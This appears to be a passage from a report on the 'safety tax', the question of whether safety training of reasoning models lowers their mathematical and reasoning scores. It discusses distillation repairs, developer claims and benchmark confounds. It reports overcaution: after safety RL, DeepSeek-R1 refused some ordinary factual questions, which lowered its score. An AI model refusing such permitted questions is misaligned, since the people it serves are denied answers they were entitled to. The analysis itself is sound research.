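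The developers used three checkpoints from their own training as teachers, each for a different kind of prompt. The mathematics teacher was the model from before any RL, which implies that it was still their best model at mathematics. In a run on mathematics alone, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 steps, matching the teacher. If that run started from the model after the first RL stages, those stages had lowered the score by about two points, which is less than one of the exam's 30 problems.

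*GLM-5* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu AI ended its model's training with a similar repair. The developers warn that optimising for one objective after another can cause a "cumulative degradation" of earlier abilities. They use the last checkpoint of each earlier stage as a teacher and draw prompts from that teacher's training data.

DeepSeek-AI has since adopted a similar method for DeepSeek-V4, which replaces the merged RL stage of earlier models with distillation from several teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). DeepSeek's version compares the probabilities of every possible next token, whereas NVIDIA's uses only the token that the student wrote. The survey describes such a teacher as "a memory of a previous training stage".

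Distillation of this kind could restore reasoning after safety training, but the right teacher would depend on the prompt. A checkpoint from before safety training is a good teacher for mathematics problems. On harmful requests, it would teach the model to comply again, so the developer would need to use a safety-trained teacher for those. Either teacher could be reasonable for borderline questions, such as how a toxin works.

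### Why the remedies do not measure the loss

These pipelines are good evidence that developers encountered forgetting, because several companies changed expensive procedures and gave forgetting as a reason. The pipelines are much weaker evidence about how large the losses were, and they provide almost no evidence about losses from safety training in particular.

Distillation can take so little compute that a developer might add it to recover even a single point. Yang and colleagues report that distillation usually converged within 40 to 50 steps. The Qwen team compared distillation with RL in an 8-billion-parameter model, starting both from the same checkpoint. RL took 17,920 GPU hours and reached 67.6% on AIME 2024, while on-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU hours and reached 74.4%.

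Developers had other reasons for their choices. NVIDIA's separate stages save computation, because answers within one subject take similar amounts of time to write and check. The stages also let NVIDIA choose suitable settings for each subject. DeepSeek-AI's specialist models reduce forgetting and also produce training data.

The developers' explanations also differ. DeepSeek-AI says that merged training avoids forgetting, while NVIDIA says that separate RL stages rarely cause it. Both may be right about their own models. Testing the two claims would require training one model both ways with the same data and amount of computation, which neither developer reports doing.

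The largest losses in *Safety Tax* came from SFT on refusals alone after reasoning training had ended, and none of these pipelines does this. The Qwen team mixed the model's own reasoning into its SFT data, DeepSeek-AI started again from a base model, and NVIDIA trained on its safety examples before RL. Small losses in released models are therefore consistent with *Safety Tax* and suggest that developers can avoid the conditions under which the loss is greatest.

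### Claims of no loss

OpenAI made an early claim, in its 2023 report on GPT-4, that alignment leaves abilities intact. The model's average score on multiple-choice exam questions was almost the same before and after RL from human feedback. But the training worsened the model's calibration, which is how closely the probability it gives its answers matches how often they are right.

The exam result is weak evidence on whether safety fine-tuning erodes long reasoning. GPT-4 had learned most of what the exams test during pretraining, and it did not write the long chains of thought that later models learned to write through RL. Joshi and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests tend to understate such losses.

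In 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains its reasoning models to recall the relevant parts of a written safety policy and reason about them before answering. OpenAI reported that this made models more resistant to jailbreaks and less likely to refuse harmless requests, which counts against the view that safer models must refuse more. These results do not settle whether the training reduces mathematical ability, because neither measures reasoning.

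The claims for Qwen3-4B-SafeRL and DeepSeek-R1-Safe are no stronger, since the first model's reasoning scores fell slightly and the second has no detailed scores.

### Versions with and without safety training

The best evidence from a developer would be a comparison of two versions of one model that differ only in safety training. Developers have good reason not to release the weights of the unsafe version, since anyone could use it for harm. They could publish its reasoning scores without that risk, but rarely do.

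DeepSeek-AI rates the reasoning of DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale as equal to that of Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, and places the standard V3.2 at about the level of GPT-5. It trained Speciale by RL on reasoning data alone, while the standard model also learned tool use and human preferences. The gap can't be attributed to alignment training, however, because Speciale also had a weaker penalty on long answers, and additional data and rewards for mathematical proofs. Either change could explain its better reasoning.

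Wang and colleagues note that the Qwen team returned to separate thinking and non-thinking models after Qwen3, and that the dedicated thinking models reasoned significantly better than the combined ones. This fits the team's suspicion that general training weakened reasoning on hard problems. But the newer models also came from a later round of training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of combining the two modes.

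Rewarding safety and reasoning in the same training stage makes the safety tax harder to measure, even for the developer, because there is no score from just before safety training. The developer would have to run the merged stage twice, with and without the harmful requests and their rewards, and compare the results. The second run would be expensive for a model trained over thousands of RL steps. A shorter pair of runs on a smaller model could give an estimate, but it might miss losses that appear only late in training.

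Selective reporting adds to the uncertainty. Technical reports also serve as advertising, so developers have little incentive to include unflattering comparisons. The Qwen team's table is more credible because it shows the company's own model getting worse at mathematics and programming.

### Refusals and filters

DeepSeek-AI gives one rough comparison of R1 with and without safety training. On Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions in Chinese, R1 scored 63.7%, below the 68.0% of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that does not reason at length. The first version of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper attributes this mainly to R1's tendency to refuse some questions after safety RL, and puts its accuracy without that training at over 70%.

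Refusals alone can lower a score by more than 6 points, a larger loss than most of those in this section, without any loss of knowledge. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and then begins to refuse 9% of them, chosen at random. It will answer 637 correctly, so its score will fall from 70% to 63.7%, although its accuracy on the 910 questions it still attempts will remain 70%. If developers published the number of refusals alongside the score, readers could distinguish this case from one in which the model attempts every question and makes more mistakes.

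Accuracy on the attempted questions can also mislead, because real refusals are not random. If a model refuses mostly hard questions, its accuracy on the rest rises without any improvement in ability. A better comparison uses only the questions that both versions attempt.

DeepSeek-AI describes a separate risk control system that it uses alongside R1. Such a system can block a harmful exchange without changing the model's weights, so it cannot erode what the model learned through RL. It can still lower a benchmark score if researchers test the model with the system active and count blocked answers as wrong.

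A filter also makes it easier to overestimate what safety training achieved. If the model alone refuses 80% of harmful requests and a filter catches three quarters of the rest, the service blocks 95%. Pairing that 95% with the unfiltered model's reasoning score would credit the training with safety that the filter added. People who download the weights and run the model without a filter get the 80% refusal rate.
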